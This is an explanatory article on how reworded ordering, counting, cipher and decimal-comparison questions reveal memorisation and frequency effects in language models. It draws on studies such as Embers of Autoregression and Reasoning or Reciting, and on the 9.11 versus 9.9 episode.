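# Changed wording in ordering and counting questions, and what it shows about memorisation in language models

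## What can a change of wording test?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and answer school exercises and riddles, put lists in order and count things. A model that gets a well-known question right sometimes goes wrong when somebody swaps a number, reverses the task or adds a qualifier. A qualifier is a word or clause that narrows, clarifies or changes the question, or only seems to.

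Researchers use this weakness as a test. They give a model the familiar question (the original) and an edited version (the variant), then compare the answers. A model that has only learned the answer to the original should fail on the variant, while one that works the answer out should get both right. This inference is less safe than it sounds, because it depends on how models learn from text, what "memorised" means and how the edit changes the question.

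### Predicting the next token

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next word. In an example with a four-word vocabulary, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. It usually picks at random, choosing more likely words more often, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The program answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote the book The Origin of Species?" the most likely next word should be "Charles", and after that "Darwin".

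The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each position compares its probabilities with the word that actually comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to that word. With the figures above and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the average penalty. Anthropic describes the pretraining of its Claude models in the same terms. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to favour answers that people prefer, which is why *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that next-word prediction is only part of how a chatbot works.

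The units are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, and notes that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can have different encodings. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters and keep merging whichever two neighbours occur together most often. In their textbook's chapter on tokens, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) run this procedure on the string ABDCABECAB. AB occurs three times and becomes one unit, then C and AB merge, which reduces the ten pieces to five. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, a frequent word is a single token and a rare one is several. A model therefore receives tokens rather than letters, which is relevant to the often-repeated question of how many r's "strawberry" contains.

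What a model learns to predict depends on its training distribution, which is the mix of texts and tasks it is trained on. Some phrasings in that mix are very common, and others are rare or absent. Most of the text comes from the web, which contains a lot of repetition. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open training set, counted word sequences in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found a stock line of forum software, "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below", around 180,000 times. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another open training set, were duplicates.

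Developers now usually filter out duplicate documents before training, but this leaves repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after one corpus was filtered this way, sentences occurring more than 20 times still made up 16.7% of the text by length, and sentences occurring only once made up 42.9%. The count treats sentences as identical if they differ only in a number or a date, so it includes stock sentences filled in with different values. Most of the heavily repeated material was page templates, menus, copyright notices and advertising.

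Well-known questions presumably recur because teachers set the same exercise, forums repost the same riddle, and help pages repeat the same question and answer. Short expressions such as "in alphabetical order" also appear in unrelated texts. Training on each copy that remains after data filtering can further raise the probability of the words that usually follow.

### Four ways to arrive at 76

MMLU, a widely used test for language models, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. One of its mathematics questions, which Jurafsky and Martin reprint, is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. A model could produce the answer, 76, in very different ways.

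The most literal kind of memorisation is verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. A model that had memorised this item could complete it from its opening words, including the four answer options (75, 76, 22 and 23) in their original order. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers test for this ability by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it produces the exact ending. An exact match does not always show that the model has stored the text, because any model that can count will continue "1, 2, 3, 4" just as thousands of web pages do. For this reason, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts even exact copies into three categories. Models also very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contained it, as *FictionalQA* (2025) points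 out.

Answer recall, a looser notion, means giving the answer that usually follows a phrasing without working it out from the question. Here the model would produce "76" without counting, because "76" came after this question in its training text. Recall is fine when there is nothing to work out, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", which *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example of a stored fact. A counting question does need working out, and recall skips that step even when it gives the right answer.

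In template recall, the model applies the solution method that usually goes with a kind of question, whether or not it fits. The usual method for "how many numbers from here to there" is to subtract the first from the last and add one, as in 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. The model calculates with the numbers in the question but chooses the method out of habit. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, is an extreme case. Jurafsky and Martin describe how it matched sentences of the form "I need X" and replied "What would it mean to you if you got X?", whatever X was.

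Generalisation, finally, is correct performance on cases that were not in training, by a method that does not depend on having seen them. For this question, such a method would look at the size of the steps in the list as well as at its ends:

$$\text{count} = \frac{\text{last} - \text{first}}{\text{step}} + 1 = \frac{100 - 25}{1} + 1 = 76$$

All of these routes lead to 76, so a correct answer to the original question doesn't show which one the model took. Small changes to the question reveal more. If the list starts at 26, the right answer is 75. A model that recalls the old answer still gives 76, but one that uses the template gives 75, just as one that understands the question would. If the list instead runs in fives (25, 30, ..., 100), the right answer is 16, and the template also fails because it still gives 76.

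A model may have stored an answer and also be able to compute it, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that generalising well requires some memorisation. Xiong and colleagues list telling useful generalisation from memorisation among the field's open questions. The distinction matters because people read test scores as evidence of an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer is as important as whether the answer is right. It also argues that memorising even part of the answer can spoil the test.

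### Clarifying, answer-changing and inert edits

Many questions have more than one correct answer because their wording is ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin ask how many words there are in a sentence about picnickers who "lay back on the grass and looked at the stars". The full sentence has 16, or 18 if its comma and full stop count as words, or 14 if "the", which occurs three times, counts only once. A clarifying edit specifies which meaning the questioner intends. For example, adding "as decimal numbers" to a question about which of two numbers is bigger rules out reading them as dates or software versions. A competent solver should then use the specified meaning, so its answer may differ from the one it gave to the original question without either being a mistake.

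An answer-changing edit makes a different answer correct, so the solver should change its answer. Examples include adding "in reverse order" to a sorting task and altering a riddle so that its usual answer is wrong. The edit can be a single word, as when Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) contrast "Is John a teacher?" with "Is John an accredited teacher?" in *Beyond Accuracy*. An inert edit, such as adding an irrelevant fact, changes neither the meaning nor the correct answer, so the solver should keep its answer.

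Requests to sort the list 10, 9, 2, 9, 33 and to say how many numbers it contains are both slightly ambiguous. Most people would sort the entries by size, but software that treats them as text compares them character by character and puts 10 before 2. The count depends on whether the repeated 9 is counted once or twice.

| Edit | Correct result of sorting | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 9, 9, 10, 33 (as text: 10, 2, 33, 9, 9) | 5 (4 if the repeated 9 counts once) |
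| Clarifying: "by size, smallest first"; "count each different number once" | 2, 9, 9, 10, 33 | 4 |
| Answer-changing: "by size, largest first"; "count only numbers above 9" | 33, 10, 9, 9, 2 | 2 |
| Inert: "Maria wrote this list on a Tuesday" | Same as with no edit | Same as with no edit |

A clarifying edit can also specify the less usual meaning. If the list is to be sorted "as text", a model that returns 2, 9, 9, 10, 33 has given the common answer, numerical order, even though the new wording rules it out.

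Whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on the task as well as the words. If a question asks for the list to be reversed and then counted, the answer should still be 5, but the same reversal changes the result of a sort. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) makes this point about edits in general: inserting random words usually doesn't change a text's topic but can ruin its grammar.

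Software testers distinguished inert edits from answer-changing ones before Ribeiro and colleagues applied the distinction to language programs. In their "invariance" tests the output should stay the same, and in their "directional expectation" tests it should change in a known way. Both compare two outputs of one program, so a tester can often run them without knowing the correct answer to the original input. Their scheme has no separate test type for clarifying edits.

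Inert and answer-changing edits catch opposite faults. A model that ignores qualifiers passes every inert test, because the old answer is still right, but fails the answer-changing tests. A high score on inert edits alone is therefore weak evidence against answer recall. A model that treats every added clause as significant may do well on answer-changing edits but fail on inert ones, such as Maria's Tuesday. For questions with an answer key, *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) counts any change of answer after a meaning-preserving edit as a failure. It first matches different labels for the same option, so that a switch between "1" and "A" isn't counted as a change of answer.

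### Why lists, and how new a new question is

Ordering and counting suit this kind of test because anyone can check the answer by hand or with a line of code. The procedure is also short and barely changes from one version to the next. Sorting from largest to smallest takes the same comparisons as sorting from smallest to largest, with the result read in reverse. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose most of their test tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* for this reason. A person who has shown that they know such a procedure should manage its other versions equally well, so uneven performance needs an explanation.

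New test items are easy to generate. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible lists of ten whole numbers between 1 and 100. Dolma, a large open training corpus, holds about three trillion tokens (3 × 10¹²), so a random list of that length is almost certainly new to any model.

Novelty matters because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data. MMLU is on the web and models train on the web, so a high score on it may overstate what a model can do. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions as contamination. These can reach training data through blog posts, teaching materials or collections of practice questions, or because a developer added them on purpose to raise a score. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, for example, is teaching material on a public web page, and it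 prints the question about 25 to 100 with its answer. *DCR* (2025) separates exposure to a question alone from exposure to the question with its answer, and only the second gives a model an answer to recall.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data does not solve the problem, because reworded questions and fragments of solutions can still point to the answer. New questions, including published variants of famous ones, can also end up in training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how newly released tests quickly spread across repositories and forums, and how even tests with restricted access can leak in when developers train one model on the output of another.

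Editing a question to avoid contamination introduces distribution shift, a difference between what a model is tested on and what was common in its training. McCoy and colleagues compare it to the human appetite for fatty food, which helped people when such food was scarce but harms them now that it is easy to get. Almost any edit to a stock phrasing makes it rarer, even one that doesn't change the meaning. If a model fails on the edited question, the cause may therefore be the change in meaning or just the unfamiliar wording.

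The size of the shift is hard to establish from outside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the line between familiar and unfamiliar material has blurred, because training sets now often cover a considerable part of the internet and commercial developers often do not say what is in theirs. One way round this is to compare two versions of a task that require the same work but differ in task frequency, which is how often each occurs in training text. Sorting a list into alphabetical order and sorting it into reverse alphabetical order are such a pair.

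## Are rare versions of a task harder than common ones?

Rare versions of a task were harder than common ones for the language models of 2023 and early 2024, often by a wide margin. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, have since closed most of the gap on easier test items.

McCoy and colleagues predicted the gap from the way models learn, then tested for it. They borrowed the approach from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. They give the example of birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, which have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on hidden food. Language models are trained to predict web text, so their accuracy should follow the statistics of that text, even on tasks where those statistics don't affect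 the answer.

### Why a common answer can beat the right one

Sorting, counting and decoding are deterministic tasks, which means that each input has exactly one correct output. How often that output turns up in other texts ought to be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule, a basic result about probabilities, to explain why it matters anyway:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

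The left side is the probability of an answer given the question, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(output) is how common the answer is in text, whatever the question, and P(input | output) measures how well the question fits that answer. In a deterministic task the fit is zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how common the wrong answers are. But a trained model only estimates the fit, and imperfect estimates leave several answers possible. How common each one is then helps determine which answer the model gives.

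Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 29 items. The model's estimates of fit favour 29 over 30 by 0.6 to 0.4, but "30" is four times as common in text as "29". Then

$$P(30 \mid \text{list}) = \frac{0.4 \times 4}{0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1} = \frac{1.6}{2.2} \approx 0.73$$

and the model will usually answer 30. Better evidence reverses the result. If the fit favours 29 by 0.95 to 0.05, the probability of 30 falls to 0.17. The tipping point is 0.8 to 0.2, where the evidence for 29 exactly offsets the fourfold difference in commonness.

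Training supplies few examples of a rare task, so a model's estimates of fit are noisier and the commonness of the answer has more influence, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in the journal version of the work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Unusual wording in the input should matter less, because models generally cope with new inputs to a familiar task. The exception is anything a model can only remember. For example, GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures whom web pages mention most often, but for 23% of those they mention least.

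McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally performs this calculation. They claim that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones of the same complexity, not that models cannot do them. This comparison only requires treating both versions alike, so most of their tests use plain instructions, even where more elaborate ones would raise the scores.

### Sorting backwards, and a temperature formula

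The 2023 tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both set to always pick the most likely next word. To estimate how common each task was, McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text. They found 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order, a ratio of about 150 to 1.

GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 76% and 15%. In one failure, GPT-4 got most of a reversed list right but put "evergreen, exalted" before "flagrant", leaving those three words in ordinary alphabetical order in the middle of the list. The paper's journal version found the same gap in Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

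Reversing any order may be hard, however common the task is. Sorting numbers can test this, because C4 mentions ascending order 21,562 times and descending order 31,378 times, a far more even split than for alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, while GPT-3.5 sorted 66% and 58%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test is useful but imperfect, because reverse alphabetical order may need an extra step that descending order does not. "Larger than" is as easy to apply as "smaller than", whereas people recite the alphabet in one direction and web text presumably prints it that way too.

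McCoy and colleagues avoided the problem of an extra step by comparing two formulas that each take one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many worked examples. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no special use. Given the same starting numbers, GPT-4 scored 33% on the temperature formula and 0% on the other. But the two formulas gave different answers, and temperatures might be more common numbers. The researchers therefore ran a second version, choosing starting numbers so that both formulas gave the same answers. GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the familiar formula and 1% on the unfamiliar one, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%. Neither an extra step nor more common answers can explain those gaps.

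Better performance on the familiar temperature formula could still come from stored pairs of temperatures. To make this less likely, McCoy and colleagues used starting numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of web text. Both models did significantly better when the instructions mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. Those words may have triggered either stored pairs or a method the models had learned in that setting, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

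Accuracy also rose when the added sentence was "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which says nothing specific about the task. Changing the format without changing the problem can also lower accuracy. GPT-4 got 46% of three-digit multiplications right when the numbers were written in digits, but 17% when they were written as words in alternating capitals. A moderate change in score after a rewording is therefore weak evidence about recall unless there is also a control that changes the prompt but not the task.

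In the other pairs, accuracy was also lower on the rarer version. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of seven words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%, although the correct answers were the same. Both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 test words, so they could identify the letters they needed. Pig Latin, a children's code that turns "frog" into "ogfray", has several variants that differ slightly in how they treat words beginning with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy at writing them ranged from 42% for the most common variant to 23% for a rare one.

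### Ciphers and the pull of likely sentences

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but three are much more common than the rest. Explanations of ciphers often start with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

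McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift applied, showed them an example and asked them to decode 100 sentences from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82% at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at 13. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. The task's difficulty can't explain why it did so much worse at 2 than at both 1 and 3. Frequency in C4 doesn't fully match the scores either, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's undisclosed training data differed from C4. Counts from a public collection are only a rough guide to what a commercial model learned from.

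Ciphers can also test the second prediction, about probable answers. The shift stayed at 13 while the hidden sentences varied. Some were ordinary ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), some had unlikely words swapped in, and some were jumbled. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on jumbled ones. When the task was to put a reversed sentence back in order, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%.

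The errors show the bias towards common text more clearly than the total scores do. When a hidden sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". It also decoded names that people had "chanted" as names that they had "changed". At a shift of 10, where it could hardly decode at all, it answered one item with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule predicts this extreme case too, because when the evidence favours no answer over any other, the most common answer is the most probable.

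Claude 3 was a partial exception. It did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general decoding method, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

### Counting to 29 and to 30

For counting, McCoy and colleagues used lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length. The items were either different words or copies of a single character. Accuracy followed how often the correct number appears in web text more closely than it followed the number's size. If length were the only difficulty, accuracy should depend on size. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. For GPT-4 on lists of words, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size, ignoring signs. For GPT-3.5 on characters, the two correlations were almost level, at 0.84 and 0.81.

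Small numbers also tend to be common, so correlations cannot fully separate the effects of size and frequency. A further test compared numbers that are at least twice as frequent as their neighbours with those neighbours, up to two places away on either side. The average size was identical in both groups, but accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers. In the journal version, models' accuracy often spiked at multiples of 10, and frequency predicted accuracy better than size did for every model except Llama 3.

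These models' tendency to answer with common numbers raises their score when such a number is correct and lowers it for nearby numbers, so a good result at 30 overstates their ability to count. A program that rounded a rough estimate to the nearest ten would also be right at 30 and wrong at 29, without being any more skilled at counting 30 items.

### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found a similar result using a different method. They took eleven tasks that models did reasonably well and changed a rule that people normally take for granted. The tasks covered addition, running and writing programs, grammar, logic, directions on a map, drawing, guitar and ukulele chords, melodies, chess and the card game SET. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where the highest digit is 8, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89.

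A model might fail the new version only because it ignored or misread the changed rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, as 20 comes after 18. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, on some of the tasks when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check question |
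|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running Python programs | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects on a map | North and south swap | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 therefore understood most of the changed rules but still could not apply them reliably. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, correctly answered only 56% of the questions that checked whether it understood base 11, so some of its failures there may come from misunderstanding the rules. The chess result is also harder to interpret, because the question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%.

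Wu and colleagues call these "counterfactual" tasks. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that switching to base 9 only sets a new rule, whereas strict counterfactual reasoning also requires inferring unstated facts from what happened. This objection limits what the tests show about imagining alternative worlds, but the comparison between a common rule and a rare one is still valid.

### Practice, extra steps and recall

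Wu and colleagues admit that they cannot always guarantee that the rare version of a task is no harder than the common one. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that a solver could also store the tune as a pattern of intervals, so relying on the longer route is itself a sign of learning tied to one key. This reply is fair if the question is how narrow the learning was, but it is weaker evidence of recall, since a model that takes the longer route is still working something out.

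The results for number bases answer the objection better. Bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, are further from 10 than bases 9 and 11 are. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Without those instructions, it scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. Base 9 does not seem to need any extra step that base 8 does not.

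Some of GPT-4's skill also carried over to the rare version. It got 39% of two-digit sums right in base 9, where guessing would almost never give the correct answer. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, it got 88% right, against 99.9% in base 10 with the same help. The gap shrank from about 60 points to less than 12 without any retraining, which a lookup table of memorised sums could not achieve. Models and test items with high scores under the usual rule also tended to have high scores under the changed one. These figures support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

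A model can also do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones without recalling answers. A random list of a dozen words is almost certainly new in either direction, so the model has no stored answer to produce. GPT-4 seems to have had a procedure that worked much better in the direction more common in its training data. The slip from reverse into ordinary order in the middle of a list looks more like template recall. Ciphers may be different, because common words encoded with a shift of 13 recur on forums. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly at that shift and about half that share of unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues take this as a hint that it had stored the coded forms of particular words.

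None of these tests included people. McCoy and colleagues suspect that humans would show smaller gaps, and Wu and colleagues suspect that humans would close the gap given enough time. Both are plausible, but a person sorting words backwards under time pressure would presumably also make more mistakes.

### How far the gap has shrunk

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of their earlier tests on a preview version. Across five kinds of task, including sorting, acronyms and the two formulas, o1 scored about the same on the rare version as on the common one. On acronyms it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

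Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, so two of the tasks were made harder. In the sorting task, every word in the list began with "i", so the first letter no longer helped. o1 then did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the shift cipher task, the hidden sentences were improbable. o1 decoded these better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although it had handled both shifts about equally well with ordinary sentences.

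The probability of the answer still had a strong effect of its own. In the shift-cipher test, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hides o1's intermediate steps but reports how many tokens they take up, which gives a second measure of difficulty. The model used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though its scores on the two were nearly identical. It also used more for rare ciphers than for common ones, but the other three pairs of tasks showed hardly any difference.

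Models without this kind of training kept the older pattern for longer. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 English texts and 25 made of nonsense words. It decoded all the English texts at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. Two years earlier, 68% would have been an excellent score for a rare shift, but GPT-4o was writing out the letter correspondences as it decoded. When it encoded English, it gave only the final answer, and its accuracy fell from 64% at a shift of 3 to zero at 6 and 9.

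GPT-4o decoded only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts at the three shifts. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had memorised the coded forms of English words. That may partly explain the gap at a shift of 3, but GPT-4o also did far better on English than on nonsense at a shift of 9, where such forms should be rare. The model's tendency to produce likely text explains both results, because it can correct a misread letter in an English word but not in a nonsense word. GPT-4o did no better on nonsense at the common shift, although a test with 25 texts per condition could easily miss a small advantage.

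*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to write better instructions for models, provides more recent figures. It includes a decoding test with 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts, 625 in all. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words, GPT-4o 79.5%, and the reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, 98.4%. These are averages over common and rare shifts, but o3-mini made only ten errors, so any advantage on common shifts must be small. Even if all ten errors fell on the 22 rare shifts, it would still have decoded 98.2% of those words, at most 1.8 points below its score on the common shifts.

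The same model's score dropped to 24.6% under a different prompt, largely because its answers were in the wrong format. Someone who had used only that prompt might have concluded that the model was bad at decoding. The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2025, so the figures don't cover the considerably stronger systems of late 2026. Chen and colleagues also chose words that are probable in ordinary text, and o1 had already decoded common and rare shifts about equally well when the text was probable.

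## Why did the answer to "9.11 or 9.9, which is bigger?" depend on the words around it?

Whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger depends on what the numbers stand for, whereas sorting a list in either the usual or reverse order has one right answer. In July 2024 several leading chatbots chose 9.11, which is wrong for decimals, and some changed their answer when users reworded the question.

### A vote count on a singing show

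The question became famous through a Chinese television contest, *Singer 2024*. In the 13 July episode, Sun Nan received 13.8% of the audience vote and Chanté Moore 13.11%. Some viewers insisted that Moore should have ranked higher, and others asked chatbots to settle it. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*, the news outlet Yicai asked 12 leading models a similar question about 9.9 and 9.11, and eight chose 9.11. In one online poll, 8% of 5,191 respondents made the same mistake, saying that 13.11 was higher than 13.8.

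Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, and Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, spread the example on the social network X. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all answered 9.11.

The same chatbot did not always give the same answer. ByteDance's Doubao got the question wrong in Yicai's test, but The Star reported that it answered correctly, with the example that US$9.90 is clearly more money than US$9.11. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, one person found the mistake gone on 20 August 2024, while others still got it. A single try shows only that an answer is possible, and the news reports do not give error rates over repeated tries.

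### Two ways to order the same numbers

In a decimal, the first digit after the point counts tenths and the second counts hundredths. Converting both numbers to hundredths makes them comparable:

$$9.9 = 9 + \frac{90}{100}, \qquad 9.11 = 9 + \frac{11}{100}$$

The whole parts are equal and 90 is more than 11, so 9.9 is bigger, by 0.79.

In many other texts, the dot only separates two whole numbers. Version 3.11 of the programming language Python came out after version 3.9. Section 9.11 of a manual follows section 9.9, and where people write the month first, 9.11 is 11 September, two days after 9.9. Bible verses follow the same order, though usually with a colon, as in Matthew 9:11. *9.9 vs 9.11* (Zhu, 2025) collects several such cases. The rule in all of them is to compare the parts before the dot and, if those are equal, the parts after it as whole numbers. Since 11 is more than 9, 9.11 comes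 after 9.9.

Applied to decimals, this rule compares 11 hundredths with 9 tenths as if they were the same unit. Some chatbots wrote out this step. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, compares 9.11 with 9.8 and writes, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." A chatbot from the Chinese company StepFun correctly turned 0.11 into 11/100 but wrongly turned 0.8 into 8/100, according to Xinmin Evening News' *13.8和13.11哪个大？* ("Which is bigger, 13.8 or 13.11?", 2024).

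These explanations don't fully fit the idea that the chatbots simply mistook decimals for version numbers. Both describe the numbers as decimals or fractions throughout but then compare them using the rule for versions, so a model can apparently mix two readings in one answer. A model may also choose its answer first and then write an explanation to justify it. In *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024), Claude got "Is 9.11 > 9.9?" right when it reasoned first and wrong when it had to answer first. The Qwen model reasoned first, so the error in its written reasoning probably led to its answer.

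### Rewordings that changed the answer

TechNode reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi both answered the question incorrectly at first, then correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". The added phrase does not explain how to compare decimals, so it should not have helped a model that could not compare them. This suggests that both chatbots already had the skill but did not use it at first.

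The test doesn't separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of being challenged, though, because the users added the phrase after a wrong answer. Sixth Tone reports that most of the failing models also corrected themselves when reporters challenged them. With only two options, a chatbot that starts with the wrong one and gives way to any objection will switch to the right one. To separate the effects, a tester would put the phrase in the first message of a new conversation and also challenge some correct answers.

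Sixth Tone found that ChatGPT did better when asked about 13.80 instead of 13.8. The extra zero is an inert edit for decimals, but it also changes what the wrong rule produces. Comparing 80 with 11 picks 13.80, the right answer, so the improvement does not show that ChatGPT had started to compare decimals properly. The choice of numbers decides whether a test can tell the two readings apart:

| Pair | Bigger as decimals | Later as versions |
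|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 9.11 | 9.9 | 9.11 |
| 9.90 and 9.11 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 9.1 and 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 |

The two rules always agree when both numbers have the same number of decimal places. Suppose a test instead compares every number from 9.1 to 9.9 with every number from 9.10 to 9.99, leaving out the nine equal pairs. The version rule always picks the longer number, which is the larger decimal in 441 of 801 cases, or 55%. An overall score can therefore hide the fact that a model gets decimal comparisons right only by luck.

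Word order seems to have mattered as well. Volkov's *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math* relays Goodside's observation that the error appeared when the numbers came before the question, as in "9.11 and 9.9——which is bigger?", and disappeared when the question came first. Adding that these were "real numbers" did not help, but calling them double-precision floating-point numbers, a computer format for decimals, did. This is a second-hand account of screenshots and gives no counts. If it is accurate, ruling out version numbers was not enough to fix the error, since both phrases do that and only one helped.

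The effect of order may arise because these models process text from left to right. When the numbers come first, the model processes them before any word indicates what they are for. But the pattern is not general. Sandoval (2025) found in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, chose 9.11 over 9.8 even when the question came first.

A popular alternative explanation is that the mistake comes from how the numbers are split into tokens. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, notes that 9.11 often reaches a model as the three pieces "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", which can lead the model to compare 11 with 9. This helps explain why the mistake is so easy to make, but not why a qualifier elsewhere in the conversation would correct it, since the qualifier doesn't change how the numbers are split.

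### Inside the models

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce used a version of this question to demonstrate Monitor, a tool for examining what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B. Monitor shows which neurons, the model's small computing units, are especially active during an answer, along with machine-written descriptions of what they respond to. When the model wrongly said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8, the active neurons included groups linked to Bible verses and to dates, such as that of the September 11 attacks. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

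Suppressing the neurons corrected the answer, which is better evidence than a list of active neurons that might have had no influence on it. The result supports the idea that competing readings of the numbers led the model to choose 9.11. But the neuron descriptions are automated guesses, and a choice between two options can change for incidental reasons, so one corrected answer does not establish what the neurons were doing.

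Sandoval tested the same question on the same model and found that the answer depended on the prompt's layout. In 1,000 runs of each layout, the model was always wrong with the labels "Q:" and "A:" and always right with a plain question followed by "Answer:". The repeated runs add little evidence, because the model was set to pick the most likely word every time and so mostly repeated itself. The paper's appendix also contradicts its main text about which layout works. The results for other models are of little use because they include error rates of 5% and 95% from ten runs each, which ten runs cannot produce.

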